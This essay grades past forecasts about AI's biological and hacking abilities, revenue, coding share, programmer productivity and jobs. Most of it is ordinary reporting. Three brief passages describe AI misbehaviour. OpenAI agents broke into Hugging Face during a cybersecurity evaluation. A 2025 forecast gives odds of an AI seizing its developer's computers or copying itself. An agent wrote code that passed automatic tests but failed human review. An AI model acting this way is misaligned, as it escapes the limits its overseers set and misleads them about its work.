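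OpenAI's other prediction was that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent, and it has held up better. By October 2026, Marcus was listing phishing and disinformation among the technology's harms.

### A virology test passed five years early

Forecasts about biology are easier to check. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 top generalist forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated it for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular ability, and for scenarios with protective measures.

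| Scenario | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts on a virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with stronger safeguards on models and screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

The test in the second row is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions on how to fix problems in virology experiments. Most participants forecast that AI would first outperform the best of five teams of virologists on it after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 had already matched a group of top virologists by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The Institute thinks models have probably also passed a second threshold, for long written answers about biological risks.

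*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) supports the first result. Justen ran 27 models ten times each on eight benchmarks, and o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the virology test's text-only questions.

Epoch AI, apparently referring to the Institute's study, later wrote that experts had drastically underestimated "uplift", meaning how much AI helps people. But the study had compared forecasts with a test score, which doesn't measure uplift. The experts may not have separated the two sharply either. Their median risk estimate was slightly higher if AI passed a written test than if it enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, though the second is much closer to actual harm. But some experts may have taken an early pass as a sign that AI was advancing faster than expected overall.

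### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site directly tested whether AI models help novices with practical lab work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the models' usual safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resembled making a virus. They got safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed.

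The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. The medians below come from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues). The last column is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

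| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% | 1.98 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79** |

Superforecasters came closest on the success rates and virologists were furthest off, although the groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. The virologists' main mistake was overestimating beginners, nearly a third of whom they expected to succeed with the internet alone. Their medians implied a ratio of 1.33, the lowest of the forecasts in the table and close to the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task after pooling the data from all five.

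The trial is strong evidence against the predicted success rates. If 27% of people with AI could complete the core tasks, about 21 of the 77 should have done so, and a result of only four would be extremely unlikely. The trial is much weaker evidence about the ratio between the two groups, because so few people succeeded in either one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the doubling that superforecasters expected. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial's size around success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, so they also expected far more people to finish.

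### Why a model can beat virologists and barely help a beginner

From the first day, the novices could use o3, the model that had matched the virologists. Both results can be true because the virology test measures how well a model answers questions written by experts. A beginner has to know what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and do the work by hand.

The hands-on work seems to have mattered a great deal. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which novices worked on biology problems entirely at a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, so beginners can benefit a lot from these models when the task is to produce an answer.

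Participants with AI access didn't always get the most out of the models in the laboratory. Two in five never uploaded an image, though a photo might have helped a model spot a problem. The models also often recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks. But participants who used AI more were no more successful on the cell-growing task, so extra use alone wouldn't obviously have helped.

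Completing all three core tasks is also a strict measure, because one difficult task can hide progress on the others. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. If the other two tasks each had a 35% success rate in both groups (an invented figure) and success on each task was independent, the share completing all three would rise only from 6.7% to 8.5%, or about one extra person in a group of 77. When Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them.

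None of this shows what newer models can do. OpenAI has since raised its rating for biological and similar dangers, a change the 2025 survey's median respondent had thought unlikely, but it didn't base that rating on a trial like this one. After seeing the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models.

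### Forecasts of an epidemic

The same forecasters put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. That is surprisingly low, because an earlier panel had predicted that the risk would rise to 1.5% once a model passed the virology test, and o3 had already passed it. The later panel was also asked about a broader event, which included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage, so its estimate would be expected to be higher. Perhaps its members hadn't heard about o3's result, or perhaps the test seemed less important once a model had passed it.

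The trial's results changed respondents' views only a little. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

Even the end of 2028 won't show which estimate was better, because a year without such an epidemic is very likely under both. The chance of no epidemic is 99.7% if the risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if the risk is 1.5%.

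### Forecasts of hacking before Mythos Preview

Lyptus Research, a safety research organization, had measured a trend in AI models' hacking ability before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) reported the results the day before the announcement. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that take human experts just over three hours. This task length, called the time horizon, had doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. Extending that trend from Opus 4.6 gives a time horizon of about four hours for April.

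Mythos Preview seems to have done much better. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had six hacking tasks estimated to take experts eight hours or more. A later version of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. The comparison is rough because Lyptus used different tasks.

The AI Security Institute had also underestimated the pace. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. This doesn't count as a failed public forecast, though, because the February figure was internal and the institute says that its fitted curve isn't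 a prediction.

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expected AI to reach superhuman hacking ability in 2027. This longer-range forecast is still open. Dean measures progress by how long hacking tasks would take a team of five top professionals. None of the 2026 tests described here used such teams, so scoring the forecast will take some guesswork. The 2025 survey's forecast for Cybench has already proved too low.

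### How big was the jump?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a seven-month lead corresponds to tasks 2.8 times as long as expected.

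The benchmarks mostly test exploitation, which means taking advantage of a known flaw in software. Epoch AI found much less evidence of a jump in discovering flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 major organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered selected organizations up to $100 million of free model use to search their software, so many of the extra flaws may have turned up because people were looking harder. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had.

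### Breaking into whole networks

The AI Security Institute also tests whether models can take over simulated company networks. Each attack requires a long chain of steps, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to take over the first network, The Last Ones.

| Network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
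| | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (weakly defended) | Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Counting only complete takeovers can make progress look more sudden than it was. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* shows that Opus 4.6 had already averaged 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

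The AI Security Institute spent five months building the cyber test Zero Energy and did not deliberately leave a way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that they had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". He said this after the result and gave no date, so it is unclear how far off the expectation was.

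OpenAI came closer to a proper forecast. In August, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale of hacking danger. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The AI Security Institute says the Zero Energy results support a Critical rating. But OpenAI had already run preliminary tests, so it was partly reporting a result.

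Another outside test gave a less clear result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it didn't succeed against "fully hardened targets". The two testers may use different standards for "hardened". Zero Energy also had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A security team could have made a large difference, because GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tests, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

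### Were forecasters more wrong about ability or about harm?

The measurable errors are mostly about ability, and most of them are underestimates. Forecasts were too low for the virology test and Cybench, and the hacking trends were too low for Mythos Preview. Forecasts were too high for the laboratory trial, which is the main evidence on practical help. A forecaster who had known o3's virology score in advance might have done even worse at predicting the trial.

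Few predictions about harm from hacking can be scored. Skeptics of the alarm over Mythos Preview pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as good on many benchmarks and that its launch hadn't led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that some of those comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests too easy to separate the two models. The skeptics still have a point, since GPT-5.5 took over a weakly defended network in three of ten attempts and no disaster followed its release. Wiblin, who had helped raise the alarm in a video days after the announcement, was "50/50" on the question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

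As with GPT-2, the developer's caution makes the warning hard to judge. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, which used it to fix their software. If few attacks followed, the danger may have been exaggerated, or the precautions may have worked.

Most of the warnings described here were about people misusing a model, but some harm came from the models themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Dean's 2025 forecast partly covered this kind of harm by giving probabilities that an AI would take control of its developer's computers or copy itself elsewhere.

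## Was AI's effect on work and revenue overestimated or underestimated?

A common claim is that people overestimate what AI agents will do on their own and underestimate how fast AI will spread. Sales have grown faster than even the AI companies expected, which fits the claim about AI's spread well. What executives said about agents in 2025 fits the claim about overestimation, though they were mostly too early rather than wrong about the direction. The deadline for the boldest prediction about jobs is 2030.

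### Would anyone find a use for GPT-4?

The blogger nostalgebraist refused to forecast GPT-4's abilities but predicted that the model "won't be very useful, and won't see much practical use". nostalgebraist expected companies to buy it for the same kinds of work as GPT-3, mostly marketing copy and some help with coding, and in roughly the same amounts. The prediction covered at least the first year after GPT-4 went on sale, until March 2024.

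The reasoning in *gpt-4 prediction* was mostly about how language models were sold and used, and had little to do with how good GPT-4 would be. Nostalgebraist thought OpenAI was awe-inspiring at research but much weaker at product design, and that nobody yet knew what language models were reliably good for. Nostalgebraist compared OpenAI to a company that had discovered nuclear fission and sold it through a panel with thousands of mysterious knobs, where each setting builds a different reactor at the customer's expense. Fission is worth a fortune, but few customers would find a setting that made them money. Nostalgebraist argued that if people fully understood how to use GPT-3, they would get more out of it than they were going to get out of GPT-4.

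ChatGPT, then a few weeks old, didn't change nostalgebraist's mind. OpenAI had trained it on human ratings to answer like a helpful assistant, which made it easy to try, but nostalgebraist thought users still couldn't tell which tasks it would do reliably. An employee at an ordinary company would try it on an ordinary task, see it fail and use something else.

The post mostly avoided precise tests, but a note at the end included one. OpenAI expected its revenue to grow dramatically, and nostalgebraist wrote that either the company's projection or the post's prediction would come true, "but not both". *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024* (Dastin, Hu and Dave, 2022) had reported the projection that December.

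| Year | OpenAI's projection in December 2022 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $200 million | $700 million from ChatGPT alone |
| 2024 | $1 billion | about $3.7 billion, as OpenAI expected that September |

The later figures come from financial documents seen by the New York Times, which Willison (2024) quotes. The 2024 figure wasn't final, but OpenAI took in $300 million in August of that year, and just five months at that level would total $1.5 billion. The prediction failed the test its author had set.

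OpenAI could have met its projection for 2023 without growing after January. The $300 million was 18 times the company's monthly revenue at the start of 2023, so that revenue must have been about $17 million a month, or $200 million a year. By August the company was earning about $80 million a month, according to Fortune (2023).

Revenue only measures how much people used the models, though, and the prediction about kinds of use held up better. The post's examples of something fundamentally new were a model that writes good, publishable novels and one that does everything expected of a junior programmer. GPT-4, with a time horizon of about five minutes, was far from doing a junior programmer's job. Most of the revenue also came from ChatGPT rather than from companies building on OpenAI's models, the customers nostalgebraist mainly had in mind. But those companies were expected to bring in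 $1 billion in 2024, as much as OpenAI had projected for its entire business.

nostalgebraist called the chat window "great as a driver of adoption, if that's what you want", but mistakenly gave adoption little weight.

### Even the companies guessed too low

OpenAI's projection was too low by a factor of more than three in both years, even though it was made in a pitch to investors, where one would expect optimism. Most later outside forecasts were also too low, including the 2025 survey's and probably Cotra's for 2026, but *AI 2027* came close for 2025.

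Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may have been slightly too cautious as well. In early 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the company's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. These figures seem to be annualized. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. By 31 October, annualized revenue was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

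There are signs that growth is slowing. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), 45% more than the quarter before (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). At that pace, revenue would grow 4.4-fold in a year rather than tenfold. Anthropic also warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). But two more months at the same pace would take annualized revenue to about $104 billion, slightly more than ten times what it was a year earlier.

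It is too early to judge OpenAI's next revenue target. In November 2025 Altman said revenue was "well more" than the reported $13 billion a year and hinted that it could reach $100 billion by 2027 (Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*).

### Agents in the workforce

Altman wrote in his 6 January 2025 blog post *Reflections* that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'", and that they might "materially change the output of companies". NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* reported that agents "will" join the workforce, a much stronger claim. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said ChatGPT would soon do tasks for people such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, announced a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

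A year later Newport concluded that none of it had happened. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also thought the industry had been overpredicting. He suggested "the Decade of the Agent" as a better description than the year of the agent.

That verdict is fair for the paperwork and the hotel rooms. Altman's prediction is harder to grade because he gave no probability and didn't say how many companies had to change or by how much. Output did change at Anthropic, where the amount of code merged per person (added to the shared version that everyone else uses) in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.5 times its 2021 to 2024 level, according to Kwa (2026). So Altman was right about programming, at least at an AI company and late in the year, but too early about other office work.

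### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made a much more definite prediction about programming on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

He didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of all code produced, and a photo caption changed his "may" about the following year to "will".

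On that reading, the prediction failed badly. When the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. It estimated that AI had written 20% to 25% of the code that companies put to use. METR (2026) gives a firmer figure than Claude's estimate in a February update on its experiments with programmers. Claude Code then wrote about 4% of the changes that programmers saved to GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Other AI tools wrote more, but hardly enough to bring the total near 90%.

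Amodei defended a narrower version of his prediction. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei answered "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Headlines typically left out that qualification, as in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

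That month, Greenblatt checked the claim, partly by talking to Anthropic employees, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* The answer depended on what counts as code.

| What counts | AI's share at Anthropic, October 2025 (Greenblatt's estimate) |
|---|---|
| Merged code, whole company | about 50% |
| Merged code, a minority of teams | about 90% |
| All useful code, including scripts that people run once | probably closer to 90% than to 50% |

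People usually take "code" to mean merged code, so Greenblatt judged Amodei's prediction false even for Anthropic. Amodei's claim that the prediction had come true troubled Greenblatt more than its excessive optimism, because Anthropic wants the public to trust what it says about dangerous AI abilities.

"Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months, which Greenblatt took to imply a 65% chance of success within six months and a 35% chance of failure. Greenblatt claims to have beaten that forecast by a little over one bit on the base-2 logarithmic score. One bit means giving the actual outcome twice the probability, so Greenblatt would have put the chance of failure at a little over 70%. But this is a guess made afterward, since Greenblatt hadn't published a full forecast.

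By January 2026 some engineers had passed the mark. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, hadn't written any code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). Anthropic as a whole took longer. Its *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder's headline about this gave the figure as over 90%.

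Greenblatt had expected reaching 90% to take nine to 15 months, and May was the fourteenth month. If the odds kept rising at the same rate as between October (50%) and May (80%), Anthropic crossed 90% around September 2026, a year after Amodei's deadline. It could have crossed sooner, since the May figure, "more than 80%", is a lower limit.

Amodei was right about the direction of change but wrong about the date. His forecast was far better than expecting AI's share of Anthropic's code to stay small, but planning a year's hiring around his date would have been an expensive mistake.

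In the conversation with Patel, Amodei called his prediction "a very weak criterion" and said people had misunderstood it. His scale starts with AI writing 90% of the lines of code, then moves to all of the lines, 90% of a programmer's tasks from start to finish, all of today's tasks, and finally 90% less demand for programmers. The transcript from March 2025 mostly supports him, because he said then that people would still have to specify the design and that human productivity would rise. Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate code for the machine, already write all the lines that a computer runs, and nobody thinks they replaced programmers.

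### A trial that surprised everyone

METR tested how much AI helped programmers in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). It paid 16 developers $150 an hour to take part. They maintained large, mature open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, that took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. On those tasks, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

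Becker and colleagues also described the design to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. The table restates all the answers in terms of a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | An hour's task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
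| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterward | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| **Result** | **19% more** | **71 minutes** |

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 without). But the developers were wrong specifically about the effect of AI, and weeks of using it barely changed their minds.

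Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found support for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. In a related test described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an agent working alone on some of the same tasks often wrote code that passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. An automatically scored benchmark would have marked that code as correct.

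The result is strong evidence that all three groups overestimated AI in this setting. The 95% interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the true effect might have been close to zero, but AI was very unlikely to have cut the time by a quarter or more. The result is weaker evidence about programming in general. Becker and colleagues expected AI to help more on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial also tested people working with AI, so it didn't measure how well agents do on their own.

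### Measuring the speed-up got harder

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimated that AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample and 12% on the tasks where developers had expected it to help most.

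METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially as METR now paid only $50 an hour, so those most enthusiastic about AI didn't take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count.

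With experiments failing in this way, METR (2026) instead surveyed 349 technical workers, most of them programmers, researchers or academics, between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. For one version of the value question, the median estimates were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median prediction for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

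There are good reasons to discount these answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. The March 2025 answer also covers a time when that trial was running, and developers in the trial thought AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down.

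### Predictions about jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The one-year mark passed in May 2026, and the five-year mark is May 2030.

U.S. unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. The fast version of the forecast has failed, and for the slow version to come true, unemployment must rise by at least six points in three and a half years. Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, so the forecast will be hard to score in 2030 even if the outcome is clear.

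The evidence on young workers is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is a large gap in the group Amodei was worried about, but it doesn't mean that AI destroyed 19% of those jobs. The figure compares two groups, and some of the missing workers may have found other work. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a more general cause.

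Layoff counts are also inconclusive. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. But companies may blame AI rather than admit that business is bad. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above its trend, so AI may have added more jobs than it has removed so far.

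Newport quotes a vaguer forecast by Sal Khan, the founder of the online school Khan Academy, that AI will displace workers "at a scale many people don’t yet realize". No employment figure could show that Khan was wrong. These predictions can at least be checked, but none has reached its deadline:

| Prediction | Deadline | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI does software engineering from start to finish (Amodei, early 2026) | early 2027 to early 2028 | Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 |
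| Technical workers produce 2.5 times as much value with AI (METR's survey) | March 2027 | 2 times in March 2026, by their own estimate |
| OpenAI reaches $100 billion in revenue (Altman, November 2025) | 2027 | over $13 billion a year in November 2025 |
| AI generates 95% of all code (Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer) | about 2030 | no reliable industry-wide measurement |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment at 10% to 20% (Amodei, May 2025) | May 2030 | US unemployment of 4.0% in November 2026 |

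### Impressive early, useful late?

The developer trial fits Patel's remark that models become impressive at the rate predicted by people with short timelines, but useful at the rate predicted by people with long ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did very well on coding benchmarks while similar tools were slowing down experienced programmers.

Revenue, however, has grown faster than even the optimistic respondents to the 2025 survey predicted. If customers pay for what they find useful, AI's usefulness has also grown faster than those respondents expected.

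A defender of Patel's remark could argue that revenue is a poor measure of usefulness because AI companies have sold their products at a loss. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, which meant spending about $2.35 for every dollar it took in. The argument is weaker now that Anthropic has told investors it was profitable in the third quarter of 2026 "on an adjusted basis", as Dina reports. But Anthropic has also committed itself to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, so its future profits depend on much more growth.

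A better defense is that customers can be wrong about what helps them. The developers in METR's first trial would presumably have kept paying for a tool that slowed them down, because they believed it was saving them a fifth of their time. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. Revenue depends on what buyers believe, and METR's first trial is the only experiment described here that compared users' beliefs about AI's effect on their work with the measured effect.

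The remark also lacks a baseline. Patel told Amodei that AI ought to be easier to hire than a person, yet employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages. Anthropic's $81 billion is 0.16% of $50 trillion. AI revenue can look astonishingly high compared with earlier forecasts and tiny compared with the value of human work. Nobody with long timelines seems to have written down a revenue figure that would show which comparison to use in judging Patel's "useful" schedule.

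Amodei answered that adoption takes time even when the product works. A large company has to involve its lawyers, change security permissions and rewrite old software, so it starts months after a startup does. Patel called this "cope" because an AI worker, unlike a new employee, can read all of a company's files in minutes. Slow adoption and inadequate models probably both limit revenue, and we can't separate their effects using revenue figures alone.

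### Why four measures give four verdicts

Revenue, use, productivity and employment can each support a different view of the same forecast. A hypothetical company has 100 programmers who spend half their time writing code. It buys each of them an AI tool for $200 a month. Use reaches 100% on the first day, and the AI company's annualized revenue rises by $240,000 within a month.

Productivity changes much less. Suppose that each programmer now writes twice as much code, while the other half of the job (meetings, design and reviews) goes no faster. In a standard economic model the total output is

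output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

so doubling the code multiplies output by √2, or 1.41. This gain could still have any effect on employment. If customers want the same amount of software as before, the company needs only 71 programmers. If they want 41% more, it needs all 100, and if cheaper software makes them want twice as much, it has to hire another 41. Even a company that needs fewer people may simply stop replacing those who leave, which would show up first among young applicants and only slowly in total employment.

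Kwa applied the same formula to Anthropic, where programmers merged eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The formula takes the square root of that increase, which gives about 2.8 times the output per researcher. Since AI progress also depends on computing power, Kwa estimates that this would speed up the company's research by a factor of only about 1.8. Anthropic could therefore truthfully report a gain of 700% in code merged, about 180% in output per researcher or about 80% in research speed.

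Even the 2.8 figure assumes that the new code is as good as the old. AI tends to write longer programs for the same job, and Kwa thinks that correcting for this could lower the gain to a factor of about 2. People also use AI to build things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate chart of a project's schedule. Anthropic concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Kwa's best guess is a factor of about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

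The gap is wider across the whole economy, where AI touches a smaller share of the work. METR (2026) calculates an example in a May note on how people choose tasks for AI. A language model estimated that Claude cuts the time for the tasks people give it by 80%, which makes them five times as fast. If those tasks account for 11% of all work, total output rises by about 0.11 × ln 5, or 17%. METR thinks even this is probably too high, because these savings may not apply to similar work that people do themselves.

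According to The Decoder, faster tasks hardly show up in company accounts because companies also lose some of the gain to checking the AI's work and to procedures that nobody has changed. If AI drafts a contract in a minute but the legal department still takes two weeks to approve it, the customer waits two weeks.
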